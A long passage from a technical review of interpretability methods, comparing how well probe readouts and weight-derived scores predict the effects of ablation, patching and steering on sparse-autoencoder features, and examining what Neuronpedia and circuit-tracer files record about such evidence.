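Researchers use readouts more to choose which features to try than to forecast effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave an early warning about this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They took 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total, and calculated two scores for each. Both scores use a list of the 20 output tokens that the feature's direction points towards. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on the list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the listed tokens became.

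Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it either did nothing or, at high strength, made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

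Depth explains much of this pattern. Input scores are high in the first half of each model, and output scores are high in the last third. The scores also depend on the token list, which is derived from weights. A feature that strongly promotes words outside its list would get a low output score despite its large effect.

Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and steered with the rest. On AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had previously scored 0.191, and the filtered features scored 0.546. The paper describes improvements of this kind as two- to threefold. But the researchers' own run without any filter scored 0.293, so the filter itself accounts for a little less than a doubling. At layer 31 it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. (Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.)

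The output score itself comes from an intervention, so this experiment mainly shows that one quick intervention predicts the result of a longer one. Later studies tested selecting features by readout more directly.

Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features per task by several rules, ablated each set on new prompts, and compared the average effects. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. The differences were large. In GPT-2, the gradient sets changed the standardised log-probability by 0.47 on average, and the probe-slope sets changed it by 0.01. Part of the advantage arises because the gradient rule selects for a large effect on exactly this output.

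FDFI did much better than the other readouts. The gradient sets beat it in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero, and in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect. On these tasks, a good statistical method can evidently find influential features from recordings alone, but it is worse at ranking them. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method ranked the feature with the strongest steering response first among the candidates that FDFI had selected. With steering at one standard deviation, FDFI did so in 4 of 28 cases, about as often as chance, and the gradient did so in all 28. The gradient's count fell to 16 when the steering strength equalled the feature's highest activation.

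Tiwari and colleagues also had a success with recorded activations. They took a truth probe from earlier work and tested it on 1,600 factual statements while instructing the model to answer falsely. They ranked features by alignment with the probe and by gradient. Of the top 50, 100 or 200 features in each ranking, only 11 to 14% appeared in both. On statements not used for the ranking, ablating features high in both flipped 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for features high in alignment only, a smaller gap than in the main experiment.

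Alignment with the probe is computed from weights, so it ignores whether a feature is active and how strongly. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features using both alignment and recorded activations, choosing the few that best reproduce the probe's output on real statements. Ablating 16 of these flipped 17.6% of answers, more than any other set of that size. In this experiment, the method that best identified features affecting the model's answers used no gradients of the model and no interventions.

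The procedure probably worked because this probe's direction happens to affect the model's answers. Removing the whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of answers, so the 16 features account for nearly all of its influence. If the direction had been a by-product, the same procedure would have found the features that make up the by-product. Researchers could only distinguish these cases by removing the direction. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, and a flipped answer does not mean that the model became honest. On 800 statements, ablating the 16 features that topped both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

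### Features that predict mistakes

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched for features that cause errors in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A classifier using SAE activations at the last token of the prompt could distinguish wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

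Such a classifier may rely on features that have nothing to do with errors, for example one that is active whenever the correct option is labelled A. The researchers therefore scored each feature for its dependence on option letters, prompt wording, answer order and topic, and excluded those that depended heavily on any of them. They also checked whether each remaining feature's direction pointed towards the correct or the wrong answer. This left 55 features. They ablated each feature, set it to its average, or steered with it, and measured the change in the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

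When the researchers edited the question or the answer options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. The selected features corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the random ones. Both differences are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the readouts carried some information about effects. But in about 41,000 edits, the selected features corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. The direction of an effect was also unstable when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt.

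At the last token, the selected features moved the margin less than random features did (0.154 versus 0.237). People usually read probes at this position, and the classifier had predicted errors well there.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran the same test on an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting hallucinations. Its features predicted errors slightly better than random features did, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.761. Intervening on them moved the margin by 1.76, more than ten times as much as intervening on the selected features, but still spoiled more answers than it corrected (9 against 5). Nearly all the HalluSAE features failed the filter for option letters, wording and topic, and their median activation frequency was 58%, compared with about 0.1% for the selected features. A feature can therefore predict errors and strongly influence the answer without causing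 the errors.

### When several scores agree

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests how much it means when several scores pick out the same feature. The researchers trained probes on SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review is positive. They used three methods to divide the probes' predictions among the features. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing out the result of a joint effort, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input use derivatives. The researchers then steered with each of 116 features and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

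For the nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other and 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effect (a rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated). None of the rankings had a detectable relation to the effect's direction. The linear probe's plain weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41, but did not predict size.

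The methods agree partly because they all explain the same probe, so three such scores amount to roughly one piece of evidence about it. The derivatives are of this probe, which the model never uses, rather than of the model's output. They are therefore not gradient estimates in the sense used for Guo and colleagues' results, although a dataset could list both in a column called "attribution".

The paper includes a test with known answers. When the researchers added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

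### Influence that a probe misses

A weak readout can also come with a large effect, which is the reverse of the problem discussed so far. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image model that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. The model has a token for each square of the image and a summary token, from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from different tokens, and also patched those tokens between pairs of images.

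In one pair, the first image contains shapes A and B, and the second contains only A. When the researchers copied the middle-layer activation at A's position from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Shape A looks the same in both images, so its token must have contained some information about the whole image that the model was using. Probes on such tokens in those layers could not decode the count accurately.

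In the final layers the result was the opposite. Probes read the count from the shape tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing to the summary token and so overwrote the patched value.

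The evidence is limited to one small model and 20 image pairs. The result for the final layers also partly follows from the design, because few or no layers remain through which shape tokens can affect the summary token. The middle-layer result is more surprising, but the probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the patch only had to change the model's answer from one number to another. Further tests suggest that the tokens hold a rough count. With three shapes in the source image and one in the target, patching a single token moved the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

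Even rough information can evidently influence an answer. A dataset that includes interventions only on features with strong readouts would miss cases like this one, as well as the language-model features that a last-token probe cannot detect.

### Predicting steering in advance

Two papers from 2026 give reasons to be more optimistic about statistics that need little compute. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered features in Gemma-2 models on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark and recorded the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They then compared this strength with the feature's crowding, which is how closely its direction resembles those of the 50 nearest features in the SAE and can be computed from the SAE's weights alone.

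Features with more crowded surroundings needed less steering strength. In Gemma-2, the rank correlations between crowding and required strength ranged from −0.29 to −0.55, excluding one layer where steering made the output incoherent. In one condition, crowding predicted the required strength better (−0.44) than a steering run at low strength did (−0.34). Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also moves its neighbours, which helps if they are also related to refusal. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features in the 9-billion-parameter model were about three times more aligned with the average refusal direction.

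The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of −0.16 to −0.27, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that could reach the threshold. Crowding helped rank the features but not predict the strength they required, since a regression on the paper's three statistics explained almost none of the variation in that strength. The researchers had also already run a brief intervention on each candidate and discarded those that barely changed the output, which left 75 of 300 candidates in the condition with the strongest correlation. The result therefore applies to features already known to affect the output.

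The paper's only readout measured how strongly a feature's activation correlates with that of other features. In most conditions, it had no detectable relation to the required strength. The small sample of text may be partly responsible, since in the 9-billion-parameter model 59 of the 75 features were never active on it.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent the change in output was across contexts and how many features in a later layer were disturbed. A regression then predicted both measurements from several statistics, including crowding, how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction points towards output tokens. For features not used to fit the regression, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement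 was 0.40 to 0.59 for consistency and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of disturbed features.

These are successes, and much of the information again comes from the weights. In GPT-2, geometry alone reached 0.52 for consistency, against 0.55 for the full set of statistics. No single statistic was best in every case, and how often a feature is active, one of the most familiar readouts, did far worse by itself than the full set. Averaged over eight measures of steering, its correlation was 0.19 to 0.45 lower, depending on the model.

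Duan also steered in new contexts with features chosen using the predictions. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent than those predicted to be messy and disturbed fewer features for the same size of effect. In Pythia-70M, they were reliably better only in consistency. In Llama-3.1-8B, they disturbed about a quarter fewer features for the same size of effect but were no more consistent. The benefit in Gemma-2-2B was very small.

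Whether such correlations are strong enough depends on the use. Suppose the predicted and actual values both follow a bell curve and have a rank correlation of 0.55. If a researcher picks the 10% of features with the best predicted values, nearly nine in ten of them will be better than the median. That is useful to someone who has 16,000 features and time to test 100. But for two features chosen at random, the predictions will rank them correctly only about 69% of the time. That is too unreliable for a dataset to give a single feature's prediction where a reader expects a measured effect.

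The two papers also predict only how strong steering must be and how tidy its results are, which is narrower than what most users want to know. Neither predicts whether ablating a given feature would make a model more or less likely to deceive someone. Duan's regression was fitted to a few hundred steering experiments in each model. This is close to the calibration described earlier, in which a researcher intervenes on a sample of features and uses the results to correct predictions for the rest. Readouts and weight-derived quantities can reduce the number of interventions needed, but researchers still have to run some.

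### The results side by side

| Study | Readout or other statistic | Intervention | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Slope of the output against a feature's last-token score | Ablating one feature | Right sign in 17–35% of cases, with zero forecasts counted as wrong |
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient estimate | Ablating one feature | Right sign in 91–97% of cases |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Alignment with a truth probe (weight-derived) | Ablating 16 features | 6% of answers flip, against 1% for random features |
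| Tiwari and colleagues | Alignment combined with recorded activations | Ablating 16 features | 18% of answers flip |
| Arad and colleagues | Overlap between activating tokens and listed output tokens | Amplifying one feature | Features rarely score high on both |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Prediction of wrong answers, after filtering | Ablating or steering one feature | Slightly larger effects than random features in the question and options, smaller at the last token |
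| *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* | SHAP scores for a sentiment probe | Steering one feature | Rank correlation of 0.26–0.28 with size, none detected with direction |
| Huang and Chang | Accuracy of a probe for the count | Patching image tokens | Mismatches in both directions |
| Khan and colleagues | Crowding of a feature's direction (weight-derived) | Steering until refusals rise by ten points | Rank correlation of −0.29 to −0.55 in Gemma-2, weaker in Llama, none among steerable features in Qwen3 |
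| Duan | Weight-derived quantities and activation statistics together | Steering with one feature | Rank correlation of 0.38–0.63 with consistency and side effects |

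## How an intervention result can mislead too

The experiments so far used intervention effects as the ground truth for grading readouts. This is fair for judging what a particular edit does to the output. But people who look up a feature usually want to know whether the model relies on it without edits, and an intervention effect can mislead them about this in several ways. If a dataset stores only the size of the effect and the label "causal", its users can't check for any of these problems.

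### A patch that works through an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units. An input x produces h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the output always equals the input, which reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output if it changed but is always zero.

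We can also patch values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching h₃ gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ has to raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and splits the increase equally, which gives h = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so this patch also has the intended effect, but it works through h₂, a unit that the network never uses.

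Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the task they used, the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had traced a signal about the order of the names to a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, and had found no significant contribution from the layer-8 MLP, which processes each token separately. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. Patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire hidden activation, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

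The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, which a matrix then compresses to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything downstream. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a residual stream direction that they consider genuine, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

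Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that these are facts about the geometry of representations and not illusions. When they apply the check to h₃ in the toy network, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so h₃ fails the check even though it is the only unit that carries the input to the output. Their calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length one returns the output to 5, but it does the same for the diagonal direction. The check therefore can't separate the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

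A comparison with the whole activation is easier to interpret. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

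In six small models, DAS directions had larger effects than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, about 90%. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how far each patch moved the model's answer towards its answer for the opposite review. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved it 9% of the way, and patching along the DAS direction moved it 86%. When they changed the training objective to matching the whole activation's effect, the DAS directions had effects close to it. The excess therefore came mostly from the original objective, which rewarded large effects.

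This comparison tests only the size of an effect. In the toy network, patching all three units also gives 5, so the diagonal direction would pass.

### Edits outside the normal range

The diagonal patch worked by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never has in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also trigger computations that no ordinary prompt would.

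To find out when this happens, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, as described in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. In the simplest version, they added units with thresholds just above the highest value that any test prompt reaches. The units stay inactive on those prompts, but an intervention that pushes activations above the thresholds can switch them on. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them.

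DAS often relied on the planted pathways. Three kinds of planted pathway push individual neurons outside their normal range. With these kinds, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she" got most of their effect from a planted pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In these tests, a dataset could not have guarded against this by storing how far each edited activation lies from natural ones. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, and two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00). Their method became unreliable when each neuron stayed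 within its own range and only the combination was unusual.

### What an ablation puts in place of the activation

"Ablation" covers several different edits. Suppose a component's activation is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the rest, and the output equals the activation. On a prompt where it is 11, we can ablate the component in three common ways:

| Ablation | Replacement | Effect on the output |
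|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean | 10, the average over all prompts | −1 |
| Resample | 9, taken from a contrasting prompt | −2 |

Zero ablation has the largest effect because it also removes the part of a component's output that is the same for every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. It also lists *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

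These choices affect published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines a circuit, a small set of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The circuit's score was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and under mean ablation it rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. The same circuit can therefore look more or less complete depending on a setting that a summary table would probably leave out.

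Zero ablation can make unimportant components look important. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), researchers tested sets of attention heads in a Llama model by zeroing all the other heads, and a comparison set preserved accuracy best in several languages. But zeroing the comparison set did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. The researchers suggest that the model had redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads had removed interference.

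### Sufficient but not necessary

The Llama result combines two questions that are easy to confuse and that have different answers when a model has backup components. Ablating a component tests whether it is *necessary* for a behaviour, and patching its activation into another run tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. The table shows how each intervention changes the output in this model and in one where A is idle and Y equals B.

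| Intervention | A is idle (Y = B) | A and B are backups (Y = A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 when X = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 when X = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 when X = 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Set A to 1 when X = 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Set B to 1 when X = 0 | +1 | +1 |

Someone who ablates the second model's two units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Someone who only patches unit A would instead conclude that A produces the answer, although the model works just as well without it.

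Real models have such backups. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads take over the Mary-and-John task when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well researchers can find these heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance. A ranking that accounts for what else has been ablated reached 0.94 to 0.97. Therefore, if ablating a component alone has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component is irrelevant.

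### Carrying a signal and computing it

*Causal Evidence*, a page from a website on validity in interpretability, notes that interventions can't distinguish a component that computes something from one that passes it on. Similarly, cutting a telephone line stops a conversation even though the line didn't produce any of it. Interventions on the residual stream are especially prone to this confusion because every later layer reads from the stream.

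Patching at several successive points helps show where a signal is added. Wu and colleagues trained DAS directions for the name-order signal at different places in layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how often each patch produced the intended answer. Patches succeeded about 11% of the time at the layer's input, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the layer's output, which suggests that the heads add much of the signal in this layer. A dataset entry with only the last figure would show that the signal is present in the residual stream after layer 8, but not where it came from.

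### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose steering raises the probability of a safe answer by 0.30 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.20 on the other 40%. The average effect of +0.10 looks like a modest success, but an auditor would want to know that steering makes safe answers less likely on 40% of prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for the Mary-and-John task as a whole but was involved in only one of the two name orders. In the second, the average effect of steering increased smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of individual prompts moved in the opposite direction.

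The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. The share of prompts with an effect in each direction would be easier to interpret, since a high variance can also mean that the effects all went in the same direction but differed in size. Searching afterwards for a subset of prompts that explains the variation is risky, because with enough candidate subsets some will fit by chance.

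### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem: its methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It cites an exhaustive study of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. It also cites a proof that existing methods for matching networks to algorithms can succeed on random networks.

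A random network still has causes and effects. Ablating one of its units changes the output, and the measured change is correct. The mistake is to conclude that the unit carries out a step of some task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes testing explanations against explicit alternatives. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised versions of the network, counts the number k that score at least as well as the real one, and calculates

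p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Full randomisation tests whether training matters at all. Alternatives that take less compute include randomising one block of the network, rotating the activations at one layer at random, and shuffling the labels.

The paper demonstrates the test only on probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. The paper's argument against causal methods relies on the studies it cites. Also, patching the whole activation tests whether a particular site in the trained network produces the effect, which a random-network control doesn't show.

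### What a reader needs to know about an effect

The full description of the GPT-2 experiment by Makelov and colleagues suggests that the MLP does not carry the name-order signal. Someone could accurately summarize the result as "a direction in layer 8 has a causal effect of 46.7%", but that summary alone suggests that the MLP does carry it.

| Setting | In the GPT-2 experiment | If a reader doesn't know it |
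|---|---|---|
| What was changed | A direction that DAS trained for its effect, in the layer-8 MLP at the last token | The size may reflect the training objective |
| To what value | Its value on the same sentence with the names in the other order | The patch could pass for an ablation, which tests something else |
| On which prompts | Name-completion sentences with both name orders | The effect may come from only one order |
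| Measured how | Average fall in the gap between the two names' scores | The model changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases |
| Against which control | The whole MLP activation, which gave −8% | The MLP seems to carry the signal |

The researchers also disagreed about which measure to use. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a model which favours one name with a probability of 0.505 could drop to 0.5025, which counts as a fall of about 50% although its behaviour is unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that a component which consistently removes half the gap is important, because three such components together would change the answer. Both figures are informative, so a dataset should store them along with the five settings.

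### Are interventions still better evidence than correlations?

Defenders of interventions can reply that interventions are still stronger evidence than correlations despite these faults, because further interventions can expose the faults. For example, like the earlier pair y = 2A and y = 2B, the model with backups and the model in which A is idle produce the same recordings, but ablating B alone tells them apart. Similarly, it took a patch of the whole MLP to cast doubt on the GPT-2 direction, and Liu and Chen identified false successes by switching pathways off.

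The reply would be less convincing if most interventions worked through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen looked for such pathways in the same four models, without planting any. With standard patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This low rate is evidence against only one kind of false pathway, because on planted pathways, the same test caught 80 to 94% of the cases in which individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was unusual. When the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement seemed to depend heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these candidate false pathways because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the model doesn't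 normally use the mechanism, and forcing neurons back into range can overstate how much the effect depended on them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions exceeded the whole activation at 90% of sites, while Liu and Chen found few problems. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies looked for different things. More than half of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured disappeared when they held the model's attention patterns fixed, and Liu and Chen's test covers only MLP neurons at the last token.

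The reply therefore holds for ablations and whole-activation patches whose settings are known. Each measures what a specific edit does to the output, which a readout cannot do. The reply is weaker for directions trained to have a large effect, because the training is then partly responsible for the effect's size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched along a direction they had chosen from recordings alone, the difference between the average activations for two classes of input. On all tasks except name completion, where this comparison doesn't apply, patching along this direction had effects close to those of patching the whole activation. Choosing a direction by a readout and then testing it by intervention gave a more faithful estimate than training the direction on the intervention.

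## What interpretability datasets and tools record today

Neuronpedia's file formats have no fields for the settings that produced an intervention effect, such as the change made and the prompts used. Neuronpedia publishes mostly readouts and quantities computed from weights, although its website also lets users run interventions. The public benchmarks SAEBench and MIB do include interventions, and a 2026 design gives each kind of evidence its own field.

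### The fields of an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. The nodes are input tokens, active features and candidate output tokens, and each link has a number showing how strongly one node drives another. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs that users had generated on Neuronpedia. Researchers can also upload graphs they made elsewhere if the files follow the format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. The same page describes a second format for the details of each feature.

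| Field | Required? | Content | Evidence kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node: "activation" | No | How active the feature is at this token | Readout |
| Node: "influence" | No | Score that decides which nodes to display | Gradient estimate, as a summary of link weights |
| Node: "clerp" | Yes | Text label | None |
| Node: "qk_tracing_results" | No | Contributions to attention | Not stated |
| Link: "weight" | Yes | Effect of one node on another in a replacement model | Gradient estimate |
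| Graph: generation and pruning settings | No | Provenance | None |
| Feature details: "tokens_acts_list" | Yes, for each example | Activations on example texts | Readout |
| Feature details: "top_logits", "bottom_logits" | No | Output tokens the feature favours and disfavours | Weight-derived quantity |

The format does not include the evidence kinds in the last column. For "weight", it gives only a data type and an example, 12.964216232299805. Every node must have a label field, but an activation value is optional, so a valid file can name a feature without recording that the feature was active.

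### How a link gets its weight

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation that Neuronpedia's own graphs use. The calculation starts from *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a model's MLP from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a *replacement model*. Transcoders make errors, so the graph also contains "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoders missed on the given prompt.

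The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. With these frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each link weight is one term of the sum:

weight = source's activation × slope of the target's input with respect to the source

If the source has an activation of 4 and the slope is 0.5, the link's weight is 2. Removing the source from the frozen replacement model, with the features in between held fixed, lowers the target's input by exactly 2. One backward pass from the target gives the weights of all its incoming links.

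The weight is exact for the replacement model, but most users want to know about the original model. The two models have the same activations on the recorded prompt because the error nodes make up the difference. They can still respond differently to an intervention, as the rival models did in the identification proof.

Suppose a model divides the pair (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the target feature equals the second number of the result, 0.8. The source feature supplies the 3. With the length frozen at 5, removing the source leaves the target at 0.8, so the link has a weight of zero. In the original model, removing the source reduces the length to 4 and raises the target to 1.0.

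A link weight is therefore a gradient estimate of an effect in the original model. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that frozen attention often hides features that matter because they direct attention, and that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of it passes through error nodes. Neuronpedia has since responded to both problems. The optional attention field in the table lists which nodes contributed to an attention feature's choice of tokens. The site also displays replacement and completeness scores, introduced in Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, which indicate how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. These scores come from the graph, so they can't show whether the original model would respond in the same way.

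### Confirming a link in the original model

To confirm a link, a researcher has to change the source feature in the original model, let attention and normalisation respond, and check whether the target moves as predicted. The researcher can do this with the circuit-tracer library by specifying a layer, token position, feature number and new value, for example (8, 3, 3829, 5.0). The library returns the new output scores and feature activations. If other features lie between the source and the target, the researcher also has to decide whether to hold them fixed, because a link weight covers only the direct route.

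Hanna and colleagues intervened on a prompt that asks Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features they labelled "Texas", apparently an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and set features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. After the edit, the model's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", with a probability of 0.303. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087.

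This is good evidence that these features can control the answer. It doesn't test the link from "Dallas" to "Texas", because the researchers edited the Texas features directly. They also suppressed Texas and amplified California at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each edit contributed to the change.

The example also shows why a record needs the exact edit. In the caption to the result, Hanna and colleagues describe the Texas features as ablated, which would mean multiplying their activations by 0. They multiplied them by −4, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. They also intervened only in layers 16 to 21, which the word "ablated" doesn't specify.

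The graph format has no field for such a result. An uploader could describe the experiment in the graph's free-text description or add a key to the generation settings, where Neuronpedia invites users to "add your own". The format doesn't forbid extra fields on links either, so someone could attach a measured effect to each weight and still have a valid file. But different uploaders would probably choose different names for it, and no program could then find all the links that somebody had tested. (A later section proposes a standard set of fields.)

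### What a feature page contains

Neuronpedia's feature pages document their readouts fairly well. The page for feature 11946 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B lists the exact SAE, where in the model it reads, the text dataset, and the sample of 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. The feature is active on 0.532% of tokens, or roughly 25,000 tokens in the sample. The page also has three labels, including "File exporting and formats", each with the method and the language model that produced it. The output tokens include "export", with a score of 1.02.

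The page doesn't sort these numbers by kind of evidence, and numbers of different kinds can look the same. On another page, Neuronpedia has a table called "Neuron Alignment" next to one called "Correlated Neurons". The alignment table is based on the weights that define the feature's direction, while the correlation table is based on recorded activations. Neuron 288 is at the top of both, with a value of +0.16 in each.

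Some labels also have a score of up to 100 for how good the label is, as evaluated by GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. A high score supports the label as a description of the text that activates the feature. This evidence is observational, so a score of 95 for the label "concealing information from someone" would not be evidence that the feature makes the model conceal anything.

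Newer feature labels combine evidence from activating text with evidence from weights. The older labelling method showed a language model only the text that activates a feature. Lin's newer method also shows it the output tokens the feature promotes, which are derived from weights, and the tokens that came next in the activating text. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page lists the method's settings as 24 tokens of text around the strongest activation and the top 10 output tokens.

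The combination often gives a better label. For one feature, the older method produced a description that mixed locations, political words and code, while the newer one produced "cities" because the top output tokens were all cities. However, someone who reads "cities" can't tell whether the feature is active on city names or makes them more likely to come next.

Some of the new labels describe an effect. When the tokens that follow a feature's strongest activations share a pattern, the method labels the feature "say" followed by the pattern. Lin gives the example of a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, labelled "say 8" because every token after the top activating token was the number 8. Lin adds that the feature's top output tokens had nothing to do with 8. The label is therefore based on what came next in existing text, which is a readout, and the weight-derived evidence doesn't support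 it.

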